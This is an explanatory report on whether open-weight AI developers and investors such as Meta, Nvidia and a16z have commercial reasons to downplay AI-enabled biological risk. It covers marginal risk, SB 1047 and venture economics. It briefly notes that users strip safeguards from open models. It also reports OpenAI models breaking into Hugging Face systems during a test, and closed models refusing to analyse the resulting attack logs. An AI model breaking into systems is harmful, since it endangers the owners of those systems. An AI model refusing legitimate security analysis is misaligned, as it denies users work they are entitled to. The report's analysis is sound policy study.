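# Commercial incentives to downplay AI-enabled biological risk among open-weight developers and investors

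## What open-weight models are and what counts as downplaying biological risk

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral publish weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and OpenAI mostly does the same.

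Governments, companies and researchers have argued for several years over whether publishing a model's weights makes it easier for someone to build a biological weapon. Companies that publish weights, their investors and advocates of faster AI development have often said that AI adds little to that danger. Many of them would lose money under rules based on the danger, and critics say this is why they make the claim. Those accused reply that some of the loudest warnings come from companies that sell closed models and might gain from rules that burden open rivals. To weigh either accusation, it helps to know what publishing weights changes and how downplaying a risk differs from doubting it.

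"Open-weight" is narrower than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that open source traditionally means sharing code, data and methods as well as weights, and that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can still run and change it, which is what matters for misuse.

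### Why release matters for misuse

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If OpenAI withdrew its support for gpt-oss-120b, every existing copy would still work.

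The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, but an open-weight model can run on a private machine where its developer sees nothing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial exception. Many people rent open models from hosting companies, which know which models they are running and could help with monitoring.

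Developers' safeguards include training models to refuse dangerous requests and, often, running separate filters on inputs and outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and undo the training. Casper and colleagues conclude that protective techniques can at best make this laborious. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel counted thousands of versions of advanced open models on Hugging Face with the safeguards deliberately removed, hundreds of them made from gpt-oss. Licence terms that forbid misuse do little to stop someone who means harm.

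Safeguards on closed models can fail too. Users get around them with prompts, and Kapoor and colleagues note that the customisation services some closed developers offer create a similar weakness. But a closed developer that discovers the problem can still respond to it. Open weights have their own benefits. They let hospitals and firms keep sensitive data in-house, let outside researchers study models directly, and spread control of the technology beyond a few companies. People can value these benefits without having a financial stake in open-weight models.

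### Uplift and marginal risk

Biological uplift is the added ability to cause biological harm that a person gains from using an AI model. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing people who have a model with people who have only ordinary tools. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools, including search engines and other models, already allow. Kapoor and colleagues based their analysis of open models on marginal risk. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, took a similar approach in its 2024 report on open weights, which also compared open-weight models with closed models and smaller ones.

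A hypothetical example shows how much a model's absolute risk can differ from its marginal risk. Suppose that of 1,000 untrained people who set out to cause serious biological harm, 2 would succeed with only search engines and textbooks, 20 with the best open-weight models already in circulation, and 21 with a newly released model. The new model's absolute risk is high because its users succeed about ten times as often as people with only search engines and textbooks, but its marginal risk is low because it adds just one success per 1,000 people over existing models. A company spokesman who says "our release adds almost nothing" and a critic who says "this model makes an attack ten times likelier to succeed" are both right, because the spokesman is comparing the model with existing models and the critic is comparing it with search engines and textbooks.

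How much risk a new model appears to add therefore depends heavily on the baseline. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release, it gave extra weight to what it called differential harm, the change relative to existing technologies, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's account of those tests, the comparison set included three Chinese open-weight models and a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse requests. That version of o3 represented the most an adversary could extract from a closed model by bypassing its safeguards. The choice is defensible but generous to gpt-oss, since a high baseline leaves less for the new model to add.

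OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than what already existed. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard keeps shifting, and the arithmetic above supports them. If ten developers in turn each add one success per thousand, each can truthfully report a tiny marginal risk, but together they raise the figure from 20 to 30. The baseline also cannot fall, because nobody can withdraw models that have already been released. Marginal risk is still the right quantity for deciding whether to block one particular release, since blocking it prevents one success, not twenty-one. But it is a poor guide to how worried a government should be overall, or to a rule that would apply to every developer.

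### Where open-weight models stand in late 2026

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The strongest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot, which published the weights on November 4, 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives its size as 3 trillion parameters. When Moonshot released it as a service in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of several other American flagships. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) says no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba make other leading open models. The best American one is Amazon's Ergo, published on December 1.

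One way to measure the gap between open and closed models is to find how long ago a public closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used this method and found on December 3 that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a broader index and found that the best open models lagged by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The average rises to six months if the open model has to beat the older closed model's score outright instead of coming within statistical range of it.

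These figures probably make open models look slightly closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that closed labs do not always release their best systems. The lag looks somewhat longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running tracker, put it at six to seven months in October. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns against drawing inferences about other capabilities. None of these estimates measures biology separately. Three to seven months is a reasonable estimate for general ability, but applying it to biology is a guess by analogy.

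Open-weight models lag behind closed models more on safeguards than on ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a model released in June 2026 that was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It reports that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI scored willingness and detail, not accuracy, so the result shows that the safeguards are weak but not whether the model provides uplift. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models and reports that the most cautious refused almost every dangerous biology prompt, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. These results reflect the safeguards as shipped, before anyone has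 tried to remove them.

Open models can probably do by next summer what the best closed models can do this winter. The lag also gives open-weight developers, and anyone else who speaks publicly about open models, some months' notice of the capabilities those developers will soon release.

### What counts as downplaying

Downplaying means presenting a risk as smaller or less certain than the evidence available to the speaker supports, whether by assertion or omission. Because the standard is the evidence at the time, someone can downplay a risk that later turns out to be small, or be badly wrong about a risk without having downplayed it. Someone who dismisses a danger in good faith, without looking at the evidence within reach, has still downplayed it. Exaggeration means presenting a risk as larger or more certain than the available evidence supports, and people who warn about AI and biology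 are as open to that charge as sceptics are to the charge of downplaying.

Honest scepticism can be mistaken for downplaying. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, and judged the research insufficient to say how much risk open models added beyond existing technology. They spelled out what evidence was missing, asked for more of it, and wrote that the risk would change as models improved, so they were not claiming that there was no risk. Four of them (Bommasani, Klyman, Longpre and Henderson) later signed the paper by Casper and colleagues, which warns that open-weight models could soon cross critical capability thresholds.

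Admitting uncertainty is different from downplaying risk. NTIA (2024) recommended in July that the US government monitor open-weight models without mandating restrictions on them. That is sensible for an agency that does not yet know how large the risk is, and it allows that the risk may be large. Uncertainty becomes downplaying when people go from "nobody has proved the danger" to "there is no danger". Özcan and colleagues say that the lack of any catastrophe so far should not be taken as evidence of safety. That is slightly too strong. A year without a catastrophe is some evidence of safety, but it is weak because serious attempts are rare and last year's models were less capable.

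A person can also accept the risk and oppose a particular rule. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, says plainly that users can often remove the guardrails meant to prevent bioweapon development. Hedlin still argues that an American ban on open models would be a big mistake, because Chinese models with weaker safeguards would replace them, and proposes public funding for safer open models instead. Readers may think this is a bad policy argument, but it does not depend on downplaying the risk.

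Silence about biological risk is especially hard to distinguish from downplaying it. A launch post about coding speed has no reason to mention pathogens, so leaving them out isn't evidence of downplaying. Silence matters more when the subject is risk. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released its most advanced open-weight series as of mid-2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, though the framework had never promised a published assessment. Outsiders can reasonably ask why, but the omission amounts to downplaying only if Meta had results that a candid account of the release would have had to include, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

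### Three tests

The definition depends on what the speaker could have known, so the date of a claim matters. In 2023 Anthropic, after testing its model with biosecurity experts, reported that AI without safeguards could help a bad actor more than internet access alone. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) quotes the company's view that the effect was "likely small today" but could materialise "in the next two to three years, rather than five or more". A person who said in early 2024 that AI added little to a search engine was therefore within the range of informed opinion. By the summer of 2025 OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a label it defined as significantly increasing existing routes to severe harm. AISI has since reported that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions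 and at troubleshooting laboratory work. These findings do not prove that a novice with a chatbot can make a weapon, but anyone who repeats the early 2024 claim in 2026 needs to support it with an argument.

Speakers also differ in what they can be expected to know. If a developer has privately tested its own model, its claims should be judged against those results as well as the public ones. An investor with no laboratory should be judged mainly on whether its claims fit the published evidence and whether it asked about the risks.

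It also matters whether the claim was specific enough to be proved wrong. Nobody could check "AI bioterror is science fiction", but they could check "This model gives an untrained person no more help than a search engine on the following tasks". *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a useful checklist from Kapoor and colleagues in six steps: specify the threat, analyse the existing risk, analyse the existing defences, give evidence of the marginal risk, consider how hard it would be to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. Few public statements complete all six. A statement that names no threat and no baseline makes no real claim about marginal risk, whichever side it comes from. Anthropic's forecast does well on specificity because it included a date, and that date has arrived.

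The last test is whether the claim changed as the evidence changed. A speaker might say that models know too little biology to matter, later that they know it but the information is all online anyway, and later still that other models already offer the same help. Each claim could be correct when made, and it is reasonable to say openly, "I was wrong about the first point, and here is why I still think the risk is low." It is suspicious when a speaker keeps the same conclusion but changes the reasons for it without acknowledging the change. The same test applies to someone who keeps predicting a catastrophe two years away.

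Of these tests, what the speaker knew bears most directly on the definition. Vagueness and rigidity are only indirect evidence, because people can be vague or stubborn for reasons that have nothing to do with biology. Two invented cases show where the judgement gets difficult.

In the first, the founder of a small open-weight company tells a newspaper in spring 2024, "Our model gives you nothing you can't find with a search engine." The company has run no tests. The claim is specific, and for a weak model of that date it may well be true. But the evidence then available supported only the weaker claim that nobody had shown the model gives you more than a search engine does. The founder downplayed the risk, in a mild and very common way, by presenting an open question as a closed one. If the founder says the same in 2026 about a far stronger model, still without a test, the downplaying is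 no longer mild.

In the second, a developer publishes a long safety report with a new open-weight model. Every sentence in it is accurate, the baselines are explicit, and it concludes that the marginal biological risk is small. But the developer left out one test, on which the model did much better than anything already available. Asked about it later, the company says that publishing the result would have shown malicious users where to look. That reason can be genuine, since some biological details are dangerous to publish, but it justifies only withholding the details, not stating a conclusion that the missing result would have overturned. The developer could have written that one test showed a larger gain and that it had given the particulars to a government institute. If including the missing test would have changed the report's main conclusion, leaving it out is downplaying by omission,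 even if the rest of the report is careful.

### Interest, motive and selection

The discussion so far doesn't depend on who gains from a claim. People who raise financial motives tend to conflate three things that need different evidence.

A speaker has an interest if being believed would benefit them, and an outsider can often establish this from a job title or a shareholding. The interest has influenced the speaker if, without it, they would have said something else or said it less confidently. Outsiders can rarely observe that, and the speaker may not know either. Employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub co-wrote the 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, along with a larger number of academics. Meta published open-weight models and Hugging Face distributes them, so their employees had a clear interest, but the affiliations don't show whether it influenced anyone. A Hugging Face employee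 also co-wrote Casper and colleagues' paper, which says bluntly that users can undo the safeguards on any open model.

Selection by funders can distort a debate even when every researcher is sincere. Suppose a hundred researchers sincerely hold views on AI and biology that range from alarmed to dismissive. An investor with a stake in open models funds the twenty most dismissive, who then have the time and travel money to testify and write. The funding changes none of their views, but a legislator who hears mainly from those twenty still gets a badly skewed picture of what researchers think. A foundation that funds only researchers who are already alarmed would skew it the other way.

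Because the twenty are sincere, the legislator would find nothing by questioning their sincerity and would learn more by asking what the other eighty think.

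## How biological-risk rules would affect open-weight developers' business

An open-weight developer gives its model away, so an outsider trying to establish its interest has to ask what else it sells and how each possible rule would affect those sales. The answers differ a good deal by company and by rule.

### How companies make money from free models

Two products are complements when a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as cheap flights raise demand for hotel rooms. A company that sells one of them gains if the other becomes so plentiful that nobody can charge much for it. Economists call this commoditising a complement, and software companies have done it for decades. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023), a critical study of how technology companies use openness, gives the example of IBM, which put $1 billion into the free operating system Linux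 in 1999, largely to weaken Microsoft.

Meta earns its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, not from selling access to models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that releasing the company's Llama models "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for a closed provider (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also cited savings as a reason to release them. In an essay that year, quoted in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, he wrote that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data-centre designs, because suppliers then standardised on them. Free models can bring similar savings when outside programmers improve them and Meta uses the improvements in its own products.

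Meta's rivals also lose pricing power. In August 2026 Meta announced that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* predicted that this would severely slow revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI. (Interconnects is the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, who helped build open models at the non-profit institute Ai2.) In an accompanying 6,500-word essay, Zuckerberg argued instead that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. PPC Land, an advertising trade site, counted 23 uses of the phrase "balance of power" in the essay and no mention of advertising.

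Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, and it also publishes its own AI models. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president there, said in January 2026 that it would feel good to call this charity, but "This is actually a business decision" (Interconnects, *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*). He gave two reasons. Training its own models teaches Nvidia what future chips must do well, which customers such as Meta will only partly reveal. And the more people build with AI, the more chips Nvidia can sell. Only the second reason requires Nvidia to publish the models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) adds that open models often run on company servers and regional clouds, whose owners have no in-house chips to use instead of Nvidia's.

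Other companies sell services around free models. Hugging Face charges for access, custom training, security and technical support. Mistral sells hosted models and versions adapted for large businesses. Moonshot and Z.ai sell coding subscriptions. Demand for these is high even though anyone could run the models themselves, because most people would rather pay for a cheap service that works. Some developers are also trying licences that require businesses building on their weights to share revenue with them.

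A good release also attracts users and attention without a sales force, and Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* notes that many AI companies have raised a lot of money with less than that. It probably helps recruiting too, since researchers like working on things their peers can see and use.

These reasons may not be strong enough to last. Lambert wrote in the same piece, in March 2026, that very few businesses have a real monetary reason to build open models, and named Nvidia as the one obvious exception. Training costs billions of dollars, and publishing the result lets competitors copy it. Meta has moved back and forth between open and closed releases. Even a modest compliance cost could lead a company with so little reason to publish to keep its weights private, but the company would also lose little by doing so. Nvidia and Hugging Face, whose sales depend on a supply of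 open models from many developers, have more at stake than some of the developers.

### What each rule would cost

SB 1047, the California bill on safety duties for developers of the largest AI models, is a useful guide to what rules might require. The "critical harms" in the bill included mass casualties from biological weapons. In July 2024, before its final amendments, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. Meta's largest Llama model at the time was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold, but its successor could easily have crossed it.

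An open-weight developer can meet a rule requiring tests before release as well as a closed one can. It still holds the only copy of the model at that point, and it can undo the refusal training to test the model as a malicious user would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The cost is mostly fixed, so it is a greater burden for small developers. If a thorough set of biological tests cost $2 million (an invented figure), it would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run and 40% to that of a $5 million one. Testing also delays release, and a rival may release a better model in the meantime. The larger commercial danger is a bad result, because a company that has documented a hazard will find it harder to publish the model or to claim ignorance later.

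SB 1047 required developers to test their models, give "reasonable assurance" that the models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and specify which test results would be enough to provide that assurance. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that such outcomes would be difficult or impossible to certify responsibly. Their objection is reasonable, and it applies to closed developers too, because nobody had agreed what result would be sufficient. But a legislature could still require the tests without requiring the assurance.

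Liability for modified versions puts open-weight developers at a disadvantage. SB 1047's duties extended to versions that other people made by fine-tuning (further training on new data), including versions without the original safeguards. Understanding AI concluded that Meta might be able to comply only by keeping the weights private. California's attorney general could have sought fines of up to 10% of the training cost, or $10 million for a $100 million model, plus punitive damages. With an unclear standard and penalties that large, a company's lawyers would tend to advise against release.

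The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought it should work this way, because a developer that could not give the assurance should not publish. Opponents replied that truck makers cannot certify that nobody will turn a truck into a bomb, and that the makers of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. But a word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's abilities, and a truck bomb kills far fewer people than a pandemic could. The analogies are fair if an AI model also adds almost nothing to an attacker's abilities, or if the worst harm it could enable is similarly limited, but much of the dispute is about whether either is true.

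A developer that is sure its model adds nothing to biological risk could still have good reason to oppose SB 1047, even though it would expect almost never to be held liable for biological harm. The bill also covered cyberattacks causing $500 million of damage, which look much more likely, and it was unclear whether a court would let a developer weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Opposition to liability therefore does not show that a company privately fears its model could help someone make a weapon.

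A rule requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model would effectively ban publishing model weights. By July 2024, SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Meta could have complied by being able to turn off its own servers, even if every downloaded copy kept running.

Tracing users is not much easier. In 2023 Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, but within about a week someone had posted it on the message board 4chan. The leak helped Meta commercially. A Google engineer argued in a memo, which also later leaked, that Meta was the one clear winner because so many outsiders were now improving its model for free. Legislators could instead require tracing by the hosting companies that run open models for paying customers. These companies could comply, though they would take on some paperwork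 and lose some business, but the rule would not cover people who run models on their own machines.

A developer can filter hazardous biological material out of the data before training. This suits open models because it needs no control over the weights afterwards and leaves no separate filter for a user to switch off. The extra work may be modest. On a podcast that Nvidia released in 2025, Catanzaro said that every organisation building language models already puts enormous effort into refining its data. Jonathan Cohen, another Nvidia vice-president, said that a customer whose policies forbid some of Nvidia's published data can leave it out and train its own version.

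Filtering training data may also make a model worse at legitimate biology, which matters to a developer hoping to sell to drug companies but hardly at all to one selling coding subscriptions. It has to be done before training, so a small company that builds on another developer's weights inherits whatever that model has learnt. A determined user who has the removed material could try to train the model on it. For most developers, a filtering requirement is still probably among the cheapest of these rules relative to the protection it might offer.

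A government could forbid developers from publishing the weights of models above some level of biological capability. Moonshot and Z.ai could still sell subscriptions but would lose the attention that free weights bring. Meta could keep its models inside its own apps but would lose outside help and the pressure that open releases put on its rivals. Hugging Face would have fewer strong models to build services on, and Nvidia would lose some customers who want to run AI on their own hardware. Understanding AI expected that SB 1047 might split the market into a stronger closed tier and a much weaker open one, which would benefit companies selling closed models.

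A ban on only Chinese models would affect the companies differently. Nvidia warned in its annual report that limits on its support for software built on Chinese open models would "negatively impact our business" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Nvidia Nemotron*). But a ban would remove Meta's strongest open competitors. Yet *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg, in an August essay, opposed restricting foreign open models and instead asked the government to remove hurdles for American ones. His position went against Meta's interest, narrowly defined, though he may have been wary of the precedent a ban would set.

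### What a disaster would cost the developer

Rules matter partly because a developer's own losses in a catastrophe would be far smaller than everyone else's. Suppose that publishing a certain model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. All the figures in this example are invented. The expected loss to society is

$1 trillion × 1/10,000 = $100 million.

If the developer is worth $20 billion, it can lose at most $20 billion before it is bankrupt, and its shareholders do not have to pay the rest. Its own expected loss is

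$20 billion × 1/10,000 = $2 million.

The other 98% of the expected harm falls on people outside the company. If a $10 million safeguard removed the risk completely, society would come out $90 million ahead, but a developer that counted only its own money would be $8 million worse off. Its own expected loss would reach $100 million only if it put the chance of disaster at 1 in 200, fifty times the true figure.

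Making the developer liable for all the damage does not close the gap, because a court cannot collect money the company does not have. The gap is wider for small companies, since a startup worth $200 million has an expected loss of only $20,000 from the same release. Compulsory insurance and duties that apply before release would help somewhat.

Closed developers face the same gap. One worth $20 billion also has an expected loss of only $2 million from a 1 in 10,000 risk. It can do more to reduce the risk after launch, but has no greater financial incentive to do so.

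The sum also leaves out the benefits, many of which go to outsiders too. If hospitals, researchers and small businesses would gain $300 million from the free model, publishing it is worth an expected loss of $100 million, and a rule that stopped the release would do more harm than good. So a developer's private accounts can make release look better or worse than it is for society. The developer also rarely has a financial reason to spend much on finding out how large the biological risk is, and it could sincerely believe that the risk is tiny because it has never had to look very hard.

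### Commercial reasons for caution

Some financial incentives discourage developers from downplaying biological risk. Businesses are reluctant to build on a model they don't trust, and a government agency choosing one may read the published tests of its safeguards, such as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. Careless releases also attract political attention. After the LLaMA leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta that it must have anticipated the potential for abuse. In August 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This commitment would be costly if the board blocked a model that Meta wanted to publish, but until that happens it is hard to tell how much it constrains the company.

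Fear of a ban is probably the strongest of these incentives. If someone carried out a biological attack with the help of an open model, governments might restrict all open models, including those from careful developers. The companies that depend most on openness would lose the most. But each developer would bear only part of the industry's loss, so each has less reason to be careful than the industry as a whole does. If ten equally large developers would each lose $1 billion from a ban (again an invented figure), a careless one puts $10 billion at risk, of which only $1 billion is its own.

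Fear of a ban gives a developer a reason both to make its models safer and to keep legislators from worrying about them. A company might filter its training data very carefully while telling a legislative committee that there is nothing to fear.

### Openness as a lobbying argument

During the debate over the European Union's AI Act, companies argued that open-source AI should be exempt because it spreads power more widely. Many of the loudest were the large technology companies whose power open-source AI would supposedly threaten, and this oddity prompted Widder, Whittaker and West to write their 2023 paper. Google warned of a "chilling effect" on open collaboration. The chief executive of GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, wanted open-source AI left out of the Act. LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data, led an open letter on the same side. Hugging Face and Stability AI, which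 sell services around open models, partly funded LAION.

Anyone can download an open model, but few can afford to train one from scratch, and running one at scale usually requires renting computers from a large technology company. Small developers who adapt open models therefore still depend on large firms. An exemption for open models could even hurt these developers by moving the duty to comply from the company that trained the model to the one that adapted it.

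Widder and colleagues also found a contradiction in the claim that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can inspect it. They agree that inspection is valuable, but it needs documentation and risk assessments, which were much of what the Act would have required and the lobbyists wanted to avoid. Permission to inspect also doesn't guarantee that anyone will. OpenSSL, the encryption software behind two-thirds of the world's websites, was running on about $2,000 a year in donations when someone finally noticed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in it.

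The authors are nearly as critical of closed developers. They say that when OpenAI argued that very powerful models were too dangerous to publish, it also advertised the power of its own. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, stood to gain from both that argument and GitHub's opposing one.

The paper makes a good case that these companies had an interest in using the language of openness. Its case that this interest shaped what they said is weaker, since much of the evidence is the match between business models and lobbying positions, and some of the rest is one Google engineer's memo. The paper is mainly about the concentration of economic power and contains little about biology. An argument for exemption can be self-serving about economic power whether or not it is right about weapons.

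The usual reply is that openness benefits the public, whoever profits from it. The authors grant much of this and say they take no position on whether openness in AI is generally good or bad. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024), a response from a group that supports openness, agrees that openness alone is "not a magic bullet". Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) write that openness allows independent oversight, but that technology giants can also use it to entrench themselves.

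Some people with no models to sell also defend the benefits of open weights. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said in July 2024 that open-weight models could help small companies compete. A more practical example of the benefits came two years later, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyse the attack logs, and they refused on security grounds. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, it did the work with open models it could run itself. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in telling that story, but it did need the open models.

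## What venture investors and accelerationist advocates have at stake

Much of the money behind AI start-ups comes from venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them later for far more. A fund can have a stake in the rules on open models even if it owns no part of an open-weight developer, because many of the companies it backs build products on models that somebody else trained, and cheap models make those companies worth more.

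### How a venture fund earns its return

Pension funds, universities and rich individuals promise money to a venture fund, which usually lasts about ten years. The firm running it typically charges around 2% a year and keeps about 20% of any profit. Most of the investments disappoint. Correlation Ventures, an investment firm, examined more than 21,000 American financings from 2004 to 2013 and found that about 65% returned less than the investors had put in and only about 4% returned at least ten times that amount.

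Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 start-ups (the figures are invented). Twelve return nothing, seven return $10 million each and one returns $330 million. The fund has turned $100 million into $400 million, and its managers keep $60 million of the profit. Without the big winner, the fund would have lost $30 million.

A rule that takes 10% off the winner's value costs this fund $33 million, more than it would lose if three of the seven middling companies also failed. An exemption for small companies does little to reassure a venture investor, because the fund makes its money from the company that outgrows the exemption, and nobody knows in advance which one that will be.

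Like any shareholder, a venture fund can lose no more than it put into a company, and it expects most of its companies to fail. A founder whose company goes bankrupt may lose nearly everything, while the fund loses one investment out of, say, twenty. The fund therefore has more reason than the founder to prefer a risky plan with a large possible payoff.

Owning many companies can also make an investor more careful. If a disaster led to a ban that cost ten developers $1 billion each, a fund that owned 10% of each would lose $1 billion, only $100 million of it from its stake in the developer that caused the disaster. Such a fund has a stronger reason than any rival developer to make the careless one take precautions, but it has an equally strong reason to lobby against the ban.

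Delay also lowers a fund's annual return. A fund gets its money back when another company buys the start-up or when the start-up lists on a stock exchange. A buyer takes on the start-up's legal liabilities, and will pay less or wait if nobody can say how large they are. A fund that quadruples its money in eight years earns about 19% a year, but if it takes ten years, it earns about 15%.

### Andreessen Horowitz and the price of models

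Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian firm, was among the most forceful opponents of SB 1047. In a letter to Senator Wiener on August 2, 2024, a16z said it had over $35 billion in committed capital and that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms, including open-source developers. Committed capital is money that clients have promised for all kinds of investment, so the figure doesn't show how much the firm had at stake in AI. TIME, citing The Information, reported that the firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023.

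Wiener had told a16z that the bill would not affect start-ups because it applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The firm replied that even early-stage companies routinely spent more than that on training, and pointed out that several companies it had invested in had raised well over $100 million. Fundraising totals are weak evidence of training costs, because a company that raises $150 million also has to pay its staff and rarely spends the rest on one model.

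The firm had a better argument about growth. It cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer using a tenth of the bill's computing threshold would reach it in about 20 months. The $100 million test would have kept many start-ups outside the bill's scope for longer, since the price of a given amount of computing tends to fall. But an investor hoping for one hugely successful company would expect that company to exceed both thresholds.

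The letter also claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way, including start-ups that use open models because they are cheaper. This exaggerated who would take on a developer's main duties. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model would become responsible for a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly as many as Meta needed to train its largest Llama. The firm also warned that start-ups could suddenly lose a model they relied on if the attorney general ordered its developer to shut it down. That danger is greater for customers of a closed model, since downloaded weights keep working.

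The firm's interest in cheap models is clearest in a policy paper from April 2026. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) cites economic research finding that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70% and saved consumers $25 billion. For a start-up with $10 million in revenue and a $4 million bill for models, a 70% cut would save $2.8 million a year, and investors might value the company much more highly as a result. The estimate probably overstates what customers would gain, since many of them kept paying for closed models when cheaper ones were available and presumably got some extra benefit from them.

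Perault and Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, want governments to punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate its development. They say that open-source developers should not be liable for what others do with their models, and that legislators should avoid outright bans and rules that open developers cannot practically meet. They also want agencies to consider open models when buying software, and governments to fund research and shared computers. Nearly all of this would help a fund that invests in many start-ups building on open models. Much of it would also help university researchers and small businesses, which is one reason the firm can easily find allies who have no money in AI.

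### Funds with money on both sides

Sellers of closed models would have lost the $25 billion that customers would have saved, and a16z has backed some of those sellers. It bought shares in OpenAI in 2023 and joined a $6 billion funding round for Elon Musk's xAI in May 2024. It also led a large round for Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models. Musk later supported SB 1047 while a16z was fighting it.

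The firm has nonetheless consistently argued for open models. In *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), an episode of its podcast released in July, co-founder Ben Horowitz called them critical for security, innovation and competition, and discussed the danger of a few leading labs dominating the industry. The firm may expect to make more from the many companies that buy models than from the few that sell them, or its partners may believe these arguments. An outsider would need to know the size and price of each stake to work out which policy would earn the firm the most.

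Y Combinator, which also opposed SB 1047, invests much earlier. In 2024 it put $500,000 into each start-up it accepted, including $125,000 in exchange for 7% of the company. Few companies at that stage can train a large model, so Y Combinator's most direct interest is in cheap access to models that others have trained. It also has old ties to closed AI through its research arm, which was one of OpenAI's original donors in 2015.

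Some investors also have money in biology, which gives them mixed incentives. In 2022 a16z raised a $1.5 billion fund for biotechnology and health care. Drug companies could suffer if developers filtered too much biology out of training data, but they could also suffer if an attack led governments to restrict laboratory work.

Biodefence companies gain when governments take biological threats seriously. Lux Capital, a New York venture firm, led a $100 million funding round for Hugging Face in 2022, and in 2025 it helped fund Valthos, a start-up that builds software to detect and respond to biological threats. Lux could therefore profit both from the spread of open models and from alarm about their misuse. These interests are unequal in size, since Hugging Face was valued at $4.5 billion by 2023 and Valthos had raised only $30 million when it launched publicly. Still, a single holding is likely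 to be a misleading guide to a fund's view of biological risk.

### What the accelerationists wrote about misuse

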